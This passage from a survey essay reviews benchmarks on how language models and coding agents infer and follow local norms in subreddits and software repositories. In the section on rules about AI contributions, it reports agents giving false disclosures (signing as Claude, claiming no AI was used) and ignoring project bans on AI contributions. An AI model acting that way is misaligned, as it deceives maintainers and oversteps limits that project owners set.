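Fifteen large subreddits are a small sample of Reddit. Lin and Wei (2026), in *CommunityBench*, covered 6,919 communities with 12,149 test items, drawn from posts between December 2020 and September 2025. For each community, GPT-4o wrote a short profile of its values and way of talking, based on its most upvoted posts and on comments from its threads. Seventeen models then attempted four tasks:

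| Task | What the model does | Measure | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | Picks the reply that the community liked most | Accuracy | DeepSeek-V3, 0.40 |
| Distribution | Estimates how approval was divided among the replies | Kendall's τ | Grok 4, 0.17 |
| Identification | Picks the community that produced a given pattern of votes | Accuracy | GPT-4o, 0.84 |
| Writing | Writes a reply in the community's style | Elo rating | DeepSeek-R1, 812 |

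Kendall's τ is the share of reply pairs that a model orders correctly minus the share it orders incorrectly, so guessing gives about 0. The Elo rating comes from contests in which three models voted on which of two replies better fitted the profile. One of these judges, GPT-4o, was also being rated.

Items in the preference task had four replies on average, so guessing would get about a quarter of them right. The best model scored 40%, GPT-4o 39% and Grok 4 37%. Size helped only a little. The largest Qwen2.5 model, with 72 billion parameters, beat the 7-billion one by only 1.5 percentage points, and the 14-billion Qwen3 model beat the 32-billion one, although Lin and Wei describe steady gains as models grow.

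Nobody could score 100% on this task, because votes are a noisy record of what a community likes. An early comment collects more votes than an equally good late one. Reddit's data also include only a comment's net score, so Lin and Wei had to estimate the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, using the same kind of beta prior as in the example of blunt jokes. Without a human score for comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 60% a well-informed member could get right.

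The high identification scores come mostly from recognising what a community talks about, not what it prefers. When Lin and Wei repeated the task without the votes, leaving only the text of the question and replies, GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy, which puts it at about 0.78, and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. A model can easily identify a thread as coming from r/NixOS without being able to predict which answer the regulars there would upvote.

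DeepSeek-R1 had the highest rating for writing but the lowest accuracy at identification, 0.29. The low accuracy may partly result from the researchers' limit of 1,024 tokens per answer, since a model that reasons at length could run out before answering. The judges also had instructions to consider only style and tone, so a reply could get a high rating for sounding like the forum even if it took a position that members would vote down.

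### What richer evidence adds, and where it runs out

Lin and Wei gave the models the subreddit's basic details, the written profile, or raw conversations. Every model they compared did better with the profile than with the basic details, and best with the conversations. A summary such as "values expertise, informal tone" leaves out how regulars react to a particular sort of remark, which seems to be part of what the models needed. This agrees with the small gain from the subreddit descriptions in the tests on 15 forums.

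Examples also help in a test of opinions. In *STEER-BENCH*, Chen, He and colleagues (2025) grouped 60 subreddits into pairs with contrasting outlooks, such as r/Parenting and r/Childfree. They gave GPT-4o comments from 2024 on topics that both subreddits in a pair had discussed, and it generated multiple-choice questions, the answer each community would give, and sample questions with open-ended answers. They labelled the communities only "r/A" and "r/B" so that GPT-4o would rely on the comments rather than on prior information about the forums.

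Each model got 12 of the sample answers on the same topic and had to pick the answer that community would choose. GPT-4o had written the samples from the same pool of comments as the questions, which should have made the samples unusually relevant. The 13 models did better with the samples than without them, but even the best got only about 65% of the questions right. The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini, so newer ones may do better.

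Chen and colleagues report that human experts reached 81%, but the comparison with 65% is doubtful. Their validation study gives human agreement with the answer key as a Cohen's kappa of 0.815, which corrects for agreement expected by chance. If the 81% comes from this figure, people actually agreed with the key about 91% of the time, assuming that both answers were equally common. They also chose between two answers, whereas the study's sample question for models has at least three. A more basic limit is that the questions mostly concern what members think, and a newcomer could know every opinion held in r/Childfree and still break its posting rules.

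In *CommunityBench*, accuracy was clearly lower for subreddits with few subscribers, which Lin and Wei attribute to there being less data about them. Since the models had a profile of every community, the drop suggests that they still relied on what they had learned in training. But the answer key is also less reliable for small subreddits, because a handful of votes may decide which reply counts as the favourite, and this would lower scores however well the models adapt.

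### Applying a subreddit's own rules

When a rule is posted, a model doesn't have to infer the norm from votes, which makes the task more like the rule-given etiquette questions. *PluRule* (Kachwala, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested models on posted rules, using 13,371 violations from 1,989 subreddits. In each case a moderator had publicly replied to a comment to say which rule it broke. The researchers paired that comment with another from the same discussion that had drawn no such reply.

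Each prompt contains one comment, the subreddit's description and all its rules. The model must pick the rule that the comment breaks or answer "No rules broken". The score is the share of answers that exactly match the moderators' decisions. Since half the comments count as compliant, a model that always answered "No rules broken" would score 50%.

GPT-5.2, set to reason at length, scored 57.7%. The open Qwen3-VL models scored at most about 52%, and several fell below 50%. Adding the thread, the original post and speaker labels raised GPT-5.2's score by only 2.7 points.

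In one r/santamonica example that GPT-5.2 got wrong, a user arguing about a hotel development wrote "You must work for Dell" and called the hotel's owner a rude name. The moderator cited a local rule against accusing people of being paid shills. GPT-5.2 instead chose the rule about respecting other users, based on the insult. That answer was understandable, since the comment was disrespectful, but only the rule the moderator cited counts as correct.

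GPT-5.2's accuracy depended on the kind of rule:

| Kind of rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Civility | 69% |
| Language | 66% |
| Self-promotion | 63% |
| Evidence for claims | 47% |
| Relevance | 44% |
| Low effort | 43% |

Rules about civility and self-promotion appear in far more subreddits than any others. Kachwala and colleagues conclude that models can enforce widely shared norms but struggle with rules that need local context. But rules about relevance and low effort are also fairly common. Models may struggle with them because their wording leaves so much open to interpretation. Everyone has a rough idea of what a personal attack is, but a comment that counts as low effort in r/AskHistorians would be a substantial contribution in r/funny.

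Scores on national etiquette are much higher. GPT-5.6 Luna got 89.5% of NormAd's scenes right when given the rule. Part of the difference comes from the tests. NormAd gives the model the one rule at issue, while *PluRule* makes it search a list. NormAd's scenes are also clearer examples than ordinary Reddit comments because their writers built each one around its rule. The models differ too, since GPT-5.2 is older than Luna.

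Errors in the answer key must account for some of the rest. Three of the researchers read 100 moderator replies, and their judgement of which rule the moderator meant matched the automatic label in 96 cases. The compliant comments were harder to check, since moderators may have missed violations. The rules date from November 2025, but the moderators' replies go back as far as 2005, so some comments may predate the rules they are judged against. Serious offences are also under-represented, because moderators often remove them without explanation, which leaves the borderline cases.

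Even so, this probably doesn't explain the whole gap. "No low-effort posts" needs far more interpretation than "Avoid eating with your left hand", which needs almost none. Differences between models on a forum will therefore come largely from how well they interpret vague rules, which the etiquette test barely measures.

### Adding past decisions

If the trouble is interpretation, examples of how moderators have applied a rule should help. Mazzoni and Failla (2026), in *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, tested this on the *PluRule* data with two models, Jev and Laya, that read ordinary text but return a choice or a probability instead of writing out an answer.

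In the six subreddits with the most data, including r/changemyview, r/excel and r/tipofmytongue, each model judged every comment twice. The first time, it was given the full set of rules. The second time, it was also given the five most similar comments from the same subreddit and the moderators' decisions on them. The list of possible answers stayed the same, so any change had to come from the added decisions. Jev's exact matches rose from 52.7% to 65.1%, a gain of 12.35 points before rounding.

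The researchers also tried cutting the list of rules down to those that moderators had cited in the data:

| What Jev received | Exact matches | Right rule, for violations | Correctly cleared, for compliant comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| All rules | 52.7% | 37.1% | 68.3% |
| Only rules that moderators had cited | 59.3% | 46.5% | 72.2% |
| All rules and five past decisions | 65.1% | 62.3% | 67.8% |
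| Only cited rules and five past decisions | 67.5% | 65.5% | 69.5% |

With past decisions, Jev became much better at naming the broken rule but no better at clearing innocent comments. The shorter list alone added 6.6 points, so part of what a newcomer lacks is knowing which posted rules the moderators enforce. Past decisions added another 8.2 points even with the shorter list, so they must also give some information about how the rules apply.

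These six forums have an unusually rich record. When Mazzoni and Failla used almost the whole test set, with past decisions only from the part of the data reserved for training, the gain shrank to 5.2 points, from 48.4% to 53.6%. Scarcity explains some of this. All 1,989 subreddits appear in the test set but only 861 in the training data, and each of the rest supplied a single pair of comments. About 40% of the test pairs therefore came from subreddits with no past decision to retrieve:

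```
(1989 − 861) / 2834 = 0.40
```

If Jev's accuracy stayed the same on those pairs, it must have gained nearly nine points on the others. Most real subreddits have few recorded removals, so the smaller figure is probably closer to what an agent could expect in a typical forum.

When given past decisions, Laya, the other model, lost 1.4 points in the large communities and gained 1.4 on the wider set, so the benefit also depends on whether a model can learn from such examples. Jev's largest gain, 22.2 points, came on a test of Facebook's hate speech policy, which has 41 categories and applies to the whole platform. Past decisions therefore seem to help with written rules in general, whether the rules belong to a small forum or a large platform.

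Some of the "past" decisions may also have come after the comment that Jev was judging, because neither the original split of the data nor the search for similar comments follows the order of events. An agent in a live forum would have only earlier decisions, and some of those would reflect rules that had since changed. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Jev on nearly the same test set without any past decisions, but Mazzoni and Failla didn't test how much it would gain from them.

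Jev's confidence also helped predict whether its answers were correct. In the six large subreddits, with all the rules and past decisions available, Jev was at least 80% confident in 45% of its answers, and 79.5% of those were correct, compared with 65.1% overall. An agent could post when it is confident and ask a moderator when it isn't. But on the wider set, only 67.6% of Jev's confident answers were correct, so this approach is less reliable where an agent is most likely to need it.

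### Training on subreddits and testing elsewhere

Local training gave the best results at recognising valued comments, but few forums have enough data for it. One alternative is to train on Reddit as a whole. Goyal and colleagues tested DialogRPT, a 2020 model that other researchers had trained to predict Reddit scores. It reached an AUROC of 0.59, about the same as GPT-4o with a plain prompt. This suggests, though only weakly because the model is old, that knowing what is popular across Reddit helps little in a single forum. Goyal and colleagues suggest sending each comment to an expert model that knows its community's norms, as in MoMoE, a moderation system by several of the same researchers. A new forum would still need an expert model trained on a similar community.

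Lin and Wei also tested transfer to a task outside Reddit. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on the preferences of the subreddits in their study and evaluated it on SocioBench, where a model must predict how individual people answered social surveys on subjects including citizenship, the role of government and social inequality. The trained model consistently did better than a model that had only a prompt describing the respondent's demographic background. This transfer ran from small groups to attitudes in society at large, while a buyer of etiquette data would hope for the reverse.

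Lin and Wei's result is not strong evidence, partly because they show the improvement in a chart without stating its size. They compared the trained model with prompted ones but not with a model trained for the same amount on an unrelated task, so some of the gain may come from practice at choosing among fixed answers. SocioBench also scores predictions of a person's own opinion, while a cultural adaptation benchmark scores how well a model meets a group's expectations. A model could correctly predict that a respondent favours higher taxes without knowing what table manners her group expects.

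The opposite direction, from countries to subreddits, may also be harder, because 75 countries give a model far fewer examples of how groups differ than thousands of subreddits do.

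## Controlled tests on software repositories

Votes and moderators' decisions are noisy records of a forum's norms. In a code repository, a program can directly check whether a contribution follows many of the project's norms, for example by looking for a new changelog entry. Researchers can therefore score an agent's own complete contribution and see how the score changes when the agent is given the norms.

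### Working code that breaks a project's norms

He and colleagues built RepoNormBench, a benchmark of 121 tasks in six fairly small Python projects, including Jinja. In each task, an agent has to add one feature. The researchers identified 160 norms in the projects' documents, settings, code and tests, and an average of about eight apply to each task.

On the "groupby" task, code written by Qwen 3.5 Flash, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, passed all 171 functional checks. The model also did much of what Jinja's contribution guide requires. It wrote tests, updated the filter's documentation and recorded there which version introduced the change, but it did not edit the changelog, CHANGES.rst. Many projects expect tests and documentation, so the model may have supplied them without reading the guide.

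A task in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into the tokens a language model reads, went wrong in a different way. DeepSeek V4 Flash had to add a way to encode text in overlapping chunks. Some text contains stray character codes that the encoder can't accept, so the existing code catches the resulting error, repairs the text and tries again, and a comment explains why. The task description included an instruction to keep this repair step in the existing path. The model kept it there, but its new path sent text straight to the encoder without it. The code passed all 18 functional checks. The model followed the norm where the description mentioned it but not in the new code, where the same reason applied.

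The researchers score an agent by its norm compliance rate (NCR):

```
NCR = average over tasks of  norms passed / (norms passed + norms failed)
```

Each task has equal weight in the score. An agent that meets six of eight norms on one task and one of two on another scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 62.5%, although it met 70% of the norms overall. The score excludes norms that don't apply or can't be checked conclusively.

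He and colleagues report separate rates for two groups of norms. Contribution norms cover tests, documentation, changelogs, style and similar duties. Behavioural norms cover what the software does, such as how its public functions work and whether it stays compatible with older code. In the table, "norms supplied" means the agent also had a package of norms that the researchers' system, RepoNorm, prepared for the project.

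| Model | Contribution norms, no guidance | Contribution norms, norms supplied | Behavioural norms, no guidance | Behavioural norms, norms supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 33.8% | 49.2% | 96.5% | 96.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 32.2% | 43.4% | 94.8% | 93.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 25.3% | 33.3% | 87.6% | 90.3% |

Agents met most behavioural norms without help, probably because code that does what the task asks usually satisfies them. Contribution norms require extra work that doesn't affect whether the code runs.

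Few solutions both worked and met every applicable norm. Without guidance, the three models produced such solutions on four, three and one of the 121 tasks. With norms supplied, they did so on ten, six and two, or at most 8.3%. These figures are low partly because a solution had to meet every norm at once. DeepSeek's overall compliance rate with norms supplied was 0.73. If an agent met each of eight norms with that probability, independently of the others, it would meet all eight on only 8% of tasks.

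### How RepoNorm infers an unwritten norm

RepoNorm prepares its package before anyone assigns a task. It stores each norm in the four-part form of rule, scope, condition and exception. For written norms it extracts these parts from the text and checks them against the source. Unwritten norms, such as the one about how Jinja's filters handle an empty list, take more steps:

1. A language model reads the code in small units and describes what each does. It notes that "first" and "random" both return the special "undefined" value when there is nothing to choose from, although their code detects the problem differently.
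2. From such observations, a model proposes a norm: filters that reduce a sequence to a single value return "undefined" when the sequence is empty.
3. The system lists every function in the file that contains the filters. A model labels each function it inspects as support, a counterexample, irrelevant or unclear. "First", "last", "random", "min" and "max" support the norm, while "sum" and "join" contradict it.
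4. A model examines the counterexamples and narrows the scope to filters that select an element from their input, which excludes "sum" and "join".
5. The system checks the narrower norm against the code again, and may search the project's history for changes that support or contradict it.

The third step guards against generalising from the two examples that suggested the norm. An agent that skipped this step might "correct" the behaviour of "sum". The system also doesn't count the agreement between "min" and "max" as two independent pieces of evidence, because they call the same helper function. If doubts remain, the system puts the norm on a list for human review and never shows the norm to the agent.

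This caution causes RepoNorm to miss many norms. The packages fully covered only 22% of the benchmark's 160 norms and partly covered another 17.5%. The norms that RepoNorm did accept were mostly accurate. GPT-6 Astra judged 86% of a sample of 300 to be correct in every detail, and human reviewers mostly agreed with the model's judgements on a smaller sample. Oldenburg and Tan's apple-gathering learner, by contrast, accepted most of the real norms along with many false ones. When He and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol review the doubtful norms and admit more of them, full coverage rose to 52.5% and precision fell to 75%.

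"Norms supplied" is therefore a weak version of a rule-given condition. The package did not fully cover most of the norms on which the researchers scored the agents, and agents also had to choose which of its pages to read. Stating every norm might have helped more.

Ordinary documentation was a poor substitute. The researchers also gave agents guides from CodeWiki, a system that explains how a project's code is organised. Contribution compliance rose by about one point for DeepSeek, fell by three for Qwen and hardly changed for Gemini. Agents seem to have needed the rules for contributors, which a description of the code doesn't provide.

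All three coding models were small, and the researchers ran each task only once per condition. The share of tasks with working code rose by 6 to 9 percentage points when agents had the norms, but none of these gains was statistically significant. The documentation checks were lenient because they looked for a change to the right document without judging whether it was accurate, but the gains in contribution compliance remained when the researchers excluded those checks.

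### Saying where the rules are, and saying what they are

*Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (Dang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) more closely matches the two conditions of cultural tests. The researchers collected 823 written policies from 12 Python projects and gave agents 500 tasks, each ending with a pull request. They used small programs to check both the result and the steps the agent took. In one condition, the prompt gave the web address of the project's policies and told the agent to consult them. In the other, the agent was told to read a local file containing all the policies.

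The first condition gives the agent more help than a label-only question about India, since the agent has the location of a guide. In 71% of runs across the study's two agent programs, the agent never tried to open it. More than half of the attempts retrieved no policy text, sometimes because the program cut off long outputs. The table gives the results for OpenHands, the program with the better scores.

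| Model | Runs that retrieved policy text when told where it was | Compliance, told where | Compliance, policies given |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 31.6% | 63.8% | 71.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.6% | 57.2% | 62.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1.0% | 56.3% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.2% | 55.3% | 67.5% |

Compliance is the share of applicable policies that the agent met. GPT-5.6 Luna consulted the policies most often but complied least, while Gemini complied slightly more even though it did not read them in 99% of runs. Most of the compliance in the first condition must therefore have come from habits the models already had. Reading still seems to help, since every model did better with the file. Kimi K2.5 gained only one point in the other agent program, where it opened the file in fewer than half of its runs.

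The benefit depended heavily on the kind of policy:

| Kind of policy | Told where | Policies given |
|---|---|---|
| Commits and Git, the system that records them | 63.4% | 90.1% |
| Pull requests and releases | 39.6% | 58.9% |
| Code quality | 41.5% | 54.4% |
| AI-assisted contributions | 20.6% | 30.7% |
| Tests | 71.0% | 74.6% |
| Language and framework style | 84.2% | 85.9% |
| Documentation | 62.2% | 62.6% |

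Compliance improved most for policies about commits. Many of these policies resemble Lewis's conventions, because another choice would have worked as well. SymPy, a library for algebra, limits the first line of a commit message to 71 characters. Django, a framework for building websites, requires an issue number in the message, while Flask, another web framework, prohibits one. An agent can't work out such rules from general principles, but can easily follow them once it knows them. Compliance with style policies improved little because agents already met most of them, presumably from having seen a lot of Python.

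Many style policies probably overlap in substance across projects, since agents meet 84% of them without reading them. The researchers conclude that policies are strictly project-specific, because they found a counterpart in another project for only 12 of the 823. But they looked for counterparts by comparing words, so they would usually miss policies that ask for the same thing in different language.

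Some errors may come from the checks. Two reviewers accepted 87% of the sample they examined, and 64% of the checking programs only approximate their policy. The researchers also took policies from the latest documentation but tasks from older issues, so an agent may have had to follow a rule that contributors at the time did not.

### Rules about AI

Rules about AI-generated contributions are recent and differ between projects, so agents have little reason to trust a default. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested agents on four kinds of rule using RepoComplianceBench, a set of 106 issues from 49 repositories. The rules ban AI contributions, require contributors to disclose them, require certain checks before submission, or reserve a step for a human.

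The four agents first worked unaided, with the rule somewhere in the repository. In another condition, the researchers copied the rule word for word into AGENTS.md, which the agent's program loads automatically. When an unaided run broke the rule, the agent received one message that quoted the rule and asked for a correction.

| Rule and condition | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
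|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban, unaided | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Ban, rule quoted | 0% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Ban, after feedback | 13% | 7% | 0% | 23% |
| Disclosure, unaided | 23% | 17% | 40% | 37% |
| Disclosure, rule quoted | 20% | 60% | 76% | 77% |
| Disclosure, after feedback | 81% | 55% | 96% | 97% |
| Checks, unaided | 54% | 4% | 92% | 42% |
| Checks, rule quoted | 46% | 8% | 92% | 42% |
| Checks, after feedback | 97% | 100% | 100% | 90% |

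The feedback rows count runs that complied unaided as well as runs that the agent corrected after feedback. GPT-5.5's 100% for checks, for example, includes 23 runs that had already complied and only two that needed feedback. Most cells are based on 25 to 30 runs.

Unaided agents opened the file containing the relevant rule in 3.5% of runs, so the differences between them mostly reflect their default behavior. GPT-5.5 normally ran the required checks and GPT-5.3-Codex normally didn't.

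Quoting the rule helped three of the four agents with disclosure, but it had almost no effect on whether they ran checks. The abstract and conclusion are more optimistic about quotations and reminders than these results justify. Feedback usually worked much better, perhaps because it was a direct request about a specific omission. Models in Li and colleagues' simulated communities also revised their beliefs most after their own violations.

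Some disclosures were false. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek sometimes signed their work as Claude, and agents sometimes ticked a box stating that nobody had used AI. A maintainer who checked only whether a disclosure was present would have accepted the false signatures.

Bans were the hardest rules to enforce. When a message quoted the ban and asked agents to withdraw, they did so in 13 of 117 runs, and GPT-5.5 never did. In all 37 unaided runs, agents also failed to leave a reserved step to a human, and only DeepSeek corrected itself after feedback, in three of nine cases. Yang and colleagues conclude that agents follow instructions that add to their work much more readily than instructions that undo it.

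The agents never submitted anything to the real projects. The researchers counted a set of commits and a completed pull-request description as a submission. This is open to objection, because a user might reasonably want a fix for private use even if the project would refuse it, and an agent could prepare one without breaking the ban. But the agent should then tell the user that the project doesn't accept such contributions, and no unaided agent declined on those grounds in any run.

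### Whether context files work

Developers increasingly put their norms in context files such as AGENTS.md. In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested whether these files help agents solve tasks by running four agents with and without them. One set of tasks came from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written a context file, and another from popular projects without one. For both sets, the researchers also had models generate context files.

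Files written by developers raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 2.4 percentage points, and generated files lowered it by 0.5 to 2 points. Neither effect was statistically significant. Generated files raised the cost of running the agents by 20% to 23%, and developers' files by up to 19%. Descriptions of how the project was organised did not help agents reach the relevant files sooner.

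The agents did follow many of the instructions. They used uv, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the context file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests, which helps explain the extra cost. Gloaguen and colleagues measured success with functional tests, so adding a changelog entry, for example, would not have changed an agent's score. Their results therefore don't show whether the files made contributions more acceptable to maintainers.

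In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of compliance in real projects by matching 6,541 commits by coding agents with the context files in force at the time. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a short script to check whether a commit followed each one. They could check 2,053 instructions against at least one relevant commit. They couldn't check an instruction such as "run the linter", because running a linter, a program that looks for mistakes in code, leaves no trace in the commit.

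On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the relevant commits, but they followed 54.4% of instructions every time and 37.3% never. Part of this split arises because a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit. Even among instructions with at least five relevant commits, though, agents followed 86% either always or never.

Faulty scripts may also have contributed. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that only 71% checked what the instruction required. The most common fault was to treat an example in the context file as a requirement. A script that looked for one file name would report a violation every time, even if the agent followed the instruction. Other scripts tended to report compliance when they found nothing to check, which would raise scores.

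The study also doesn't include agents without context files. If a file asks for a naming style that most programmers use anyway, an agent may have used it without the instruction. The 59.8% figure therefore can't show how much the written instructions changed what agents did. The differences between kinds of instruction are somewhat more informative. Agents followed 64% of instructions about implementation and 49% of those about testing, and the gap remained when Voria and colleagues excluded instructions with little evidence.

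### Norms that appear only in code review

Maintainers explain some of their expectations only when they review a change. *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SWE-Shield, a benchmark that links 495 issues to 1,787 such design constraints extracted from reviews in six projects.

One issue in Django concerned duplicate results from a database. Developers first fixed it with a function named "distinct", then withdrew the fix because it failed with PostgreSQL, a widely used database. Nearly ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose another function, "Exists". An agent running Gemini 3 Pro used "distinct" and passed every test. It could perhaps have found the withdrawn fix in the project's history, but the reviewers made their comparison in the pull request that closed the issue. A newcomer working before that discussion would have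 had to work out the constraint.

Yu and colleagues compared four models in the same agent program on the harder of the two sets of issues. Depending on the model, 37% to 43% of patches violated at least one relevant constraint. The researchers then gave the agents the constraints for each issue and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.9% to 35.3%. No model's rate fell by more than 6.35 percentage points, and three of the four models solved fewer issues after revising.

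Applying these constraints takes more than following a format. In one case, an agent had guidance to use an existing function where available. The agent recognised the function, but its patch still sometimes fell back on new code that did the same job. Language models judged whether patches satisfied the constraints, and human experts agreed with them about 81% of the time, so some of the remaining violations may be mistakes by the judging models. The models date from 2025, and newer ones might do better.

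### Comparing repositories with national etiquette

GPT-5.6 Luna is the only model tested in both Dang and colleagues' study and the 2026 rerun of NormAd, whose conditions range from giving only the country to stating the rule. Its gains from stated norms can therefore be compared across the two studies.

| GPT-5.6 Luna | Norm not stated | Norm stated | Share of errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
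| National etiquette | 55.9% | 89.5% | 76% |
| Repository policies, OpenHands | 55.3% | 67.5% | 27% |

The scores are on different scales, so the similar starting points mean little. An etiquette question has three possible answers, so a model can get some right by guessing. The questions that name only a country also include neutral scenes that are close to unanswerable, which makes stating the rule look more helpful than it is. A repository score depends on which policies apply to a task and how many of those policies agents meet by habit. NormAd also supplies the one relevant rule, whereas Luna had to pick out the policies that mattered from a project's whole list.

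A pull request also has to satisfy many norms at once. A model that applied each of eight independent norms with 89.5% accuracy would get all eight right only 41% of the time. Most of its pull requests would therefore break at least one norm, even though 89.5% looks like a good score on NormAd.

The pattern within each test is more useful than the difference between the scores. Stating a norm helps a lot when it is arbitrary and easy to follow, such as a rule about using the left hand at dinner or about the length of a commit message. It helps less with design constraints, which need interpretation, as does a subreddit's rule against low-effort posts. It makes little difference to Python style, which models mostly get right from memory. Similarly, Gemini 3.8 Flash could answer most of the etiquette questions that a rule covered when given only the country's name.

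Bans have no real equivalent in NormAd, because a model can judge Sarah's conduct unacceptable without abandoning anything. CASA, the test of web agents, comes closer. There, GPT-4 agents detected far more cultural problems when the prompt told them to stop and explain if a request broke a norm. Yang and colleagues placed the ban either in a project file or in a message after the agent had finished. They didn't test a ban in the user's initial request, so their results don't show whether agents would obey a ban placed there.

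## Agents' contributions in live projects and forums

On GitHub, a website where many projects keep their code, agents' pull requests go to maintainers, and anyone can look up the outcomes. These records show how people respond to agents outside an experiment, whereas no maintainer received the agents' work in the controlled repository tests. The records are less direct evidence about norms, because maintainers often close a pull request without saying why.

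### Pull requests that maintainers merged

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines 567 pull requests that people made with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in 157 projects between February and April 2025. It compares them with 567 that the same people submitted to the same projects without an agent. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the pull requests made with Claude Code and 91.0% of the others, a statistically significant difference.

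An agent new to a project might do much worse. Every agent pull request in the sample came from someone who had also contributed their own work to that project, and the researchers dropped 176 for which they could not find a match. Most of these agents therefore worked for someone who knew the project, could explain its expectations and could withhold a bad result. The median merged pull request by an agent took 1.23 hours to be merged, which suggests that many of the submitters were insiders.

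Maintainers can also merge a change after someone has fixed it. In 214 of the 475 merged agent pull requests (45.1%), people or agents added commits after the first submission. Watanabe and colleagues sorted these revisions by type, and one pull request could have several types.

| Type of revision | Share of the 214 revised | Share of all 475 merged |
|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 47.7% | 21.5% |
| Documentation | 29.0% | 13.1% |
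| Refactoring (restructuring code without changing what it does) | 27.1% | 12.2% |
| Style | 23.4% | 10.5% |
| Housekeeping, such as version numbers | 21.0% | 9.5% |
| Tests | 16.4% | 7.4% |

About one in ten merged pull requests had its style revised. Not all of those revisions concerned local norms. In one case, someone removed unused imports, which is good practice almost everywhere, and corrected the order of the rest, which is more a matter of convention. A housekeeping revision that changed a version number from "3.0.0-alpha01" to "3.0.0-alpha02" depended more on how that project prepares its releases.

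The researchers inferred the types from the later commits, so the figures don't show what reviewers asked for. Claude co-authored later commits in 41% of the revised pull requests, so agents made some of the repairs. More seriously, the researchers sorted only the revisions to agents' work. People's pull requests needed revision almost as often (41.5% of those merged), and style may have been just as common a reason for it.

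### Pull requests that maintainers turned down

Maintainers closed 59 of the 92 rejected agent pull requests in this study without explanation. The most common reason they gave for the others was that someone had already solved the problem another way. A few reasons involved local norms. For example, one agent had bypassed a project's own method of converting data for storage, and reviewers in another project cited its policy document when they refused a large change of little benefit.

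Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?*, studied 33,596 pull requests by five coding agents. Maintainers had merged 71.5% of them, but OpenAI's Codex submitted about two-thirds of the total and had the highest merge rate, at 82.6%. The other four agents had a combined rate of 51%. Claude Code's rate was 59.0%, far below the 83.8% that Watanabe and colleagues found for it. Sampling may partly explain the difference, because Watanabe and colleagues left out pull requests that were still open and kept only those from people who also contributed their own work.

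Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests from agents to find out why maintainers had turned them down. 38 were no longer accessible, and the researchers assigned each of the other 562 one main reason for rejection.

| Main reason | Pull requests |
|---|---|
| No meaningful human review | 228 |
| Duplicated other work | 142 |
| Failed automated checks or tests | 99 |
| Unwanted feature or change | 24 |
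| Incorrect implementation | 19 |
| Incomplete implementation | 15 |
| Only set-up or test material | 13 |
| Did not follow a reviewer's instructions | 9 |
| Description misunderstood the task | 7 |
| Licence or ownership problem | 4 |
| Submitted to the wrong branch | 2 |

The clearest failures to find a local norm are the cases where an agent sent its change to the wrong branch (a branch is a separate line of work within a repository). One maintainer told an agent that it had sent its change to "main" when it probably wanted "develop". A project's choice of branch is close to a Lewis convention, and the agent evidently either didn't know the choice or didn't check.

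In the licence cases, projects require contributors to sign a legal agreement, and Ehsani and colleagues point out that current agents cannot meet such requirements. An agent could know this norm and still need a person to sign. The nine agents that did not follow a reviewer's instructions had been told what to do, so their failures are weak evidence of how well agents infer norms.

The larger categories may include other norm violations. The *Contributing guide* for Matplotlib, a Python charting library, asks contributors to check for an existing pull request on the same issue and warns that maintainers may close duplicates. An agent that skips this check breaks a norm, but one "duplicate" in the sample was a pull request whose changes the project had combined with others. Likewise, a pull request may fail automated checks because it breaks a project's style rules or because it contains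 an ordinary bug.

The apparent cost of breaking norms therefore depends on what one counts. About 28.5% of all the pull requests remained unmerged. If the sample represents them, the reasons account for these shares of everything agents submitted:

```
wrong branch and licence:                  6 / 562 × 28.5% =  0.3%
also unwanted changes and
  instructions not followed:              39 / 562 × 28.5% =  2.0%
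also duplicates and failed checks:       280 / 562 × 28.5% = 14.2%
```

These estimates are rough, because the researchers balanced their sample across the five agents and nobody knows what a reviewer would have said about the 228 unreviewed pull requests. But even the highest estimate is much smaller than the gap in merge rates between Codex and GitHub Copilot, whose rate was 43.0%.

Much of that gap may come from how people use the agents, including which tasks they assign. Maintainers merged 84% of documentation changes but only 55% of performance improvements. Users also differ in how much they check before submitting and in whether they give the agent a context file. An agent such as Cursor can run models from several companies, so its merge rate doesn't describe any one model. None of these studies recorded the models' scores on a cultural adaptation benchmark, so they can't show whether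 models that know more etiquette get more of their work accepted.

In *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?*, Alam, Mondal and Roy (2026) examined bug fixes by coding agents and compiled 12 reasons for failure from 326 pull requests that maintainers had closed without merging. The 8,106 pull requests in their study come from the same dataset that Ehsani and colleagues used, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

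### Habits that agents bring to a project

An agent can also break a norm by doing what it does everywhere else. Hora and Robbes (2026), in *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?*, studied one such habit, the use of mocks in tests. A mock replaces something the code depends on, such as a database, during a test. Mocks make tests fast and repeatable, but a test that uses one can pass even when the real database would cause a failure. Programmers disagree about how often to use them.

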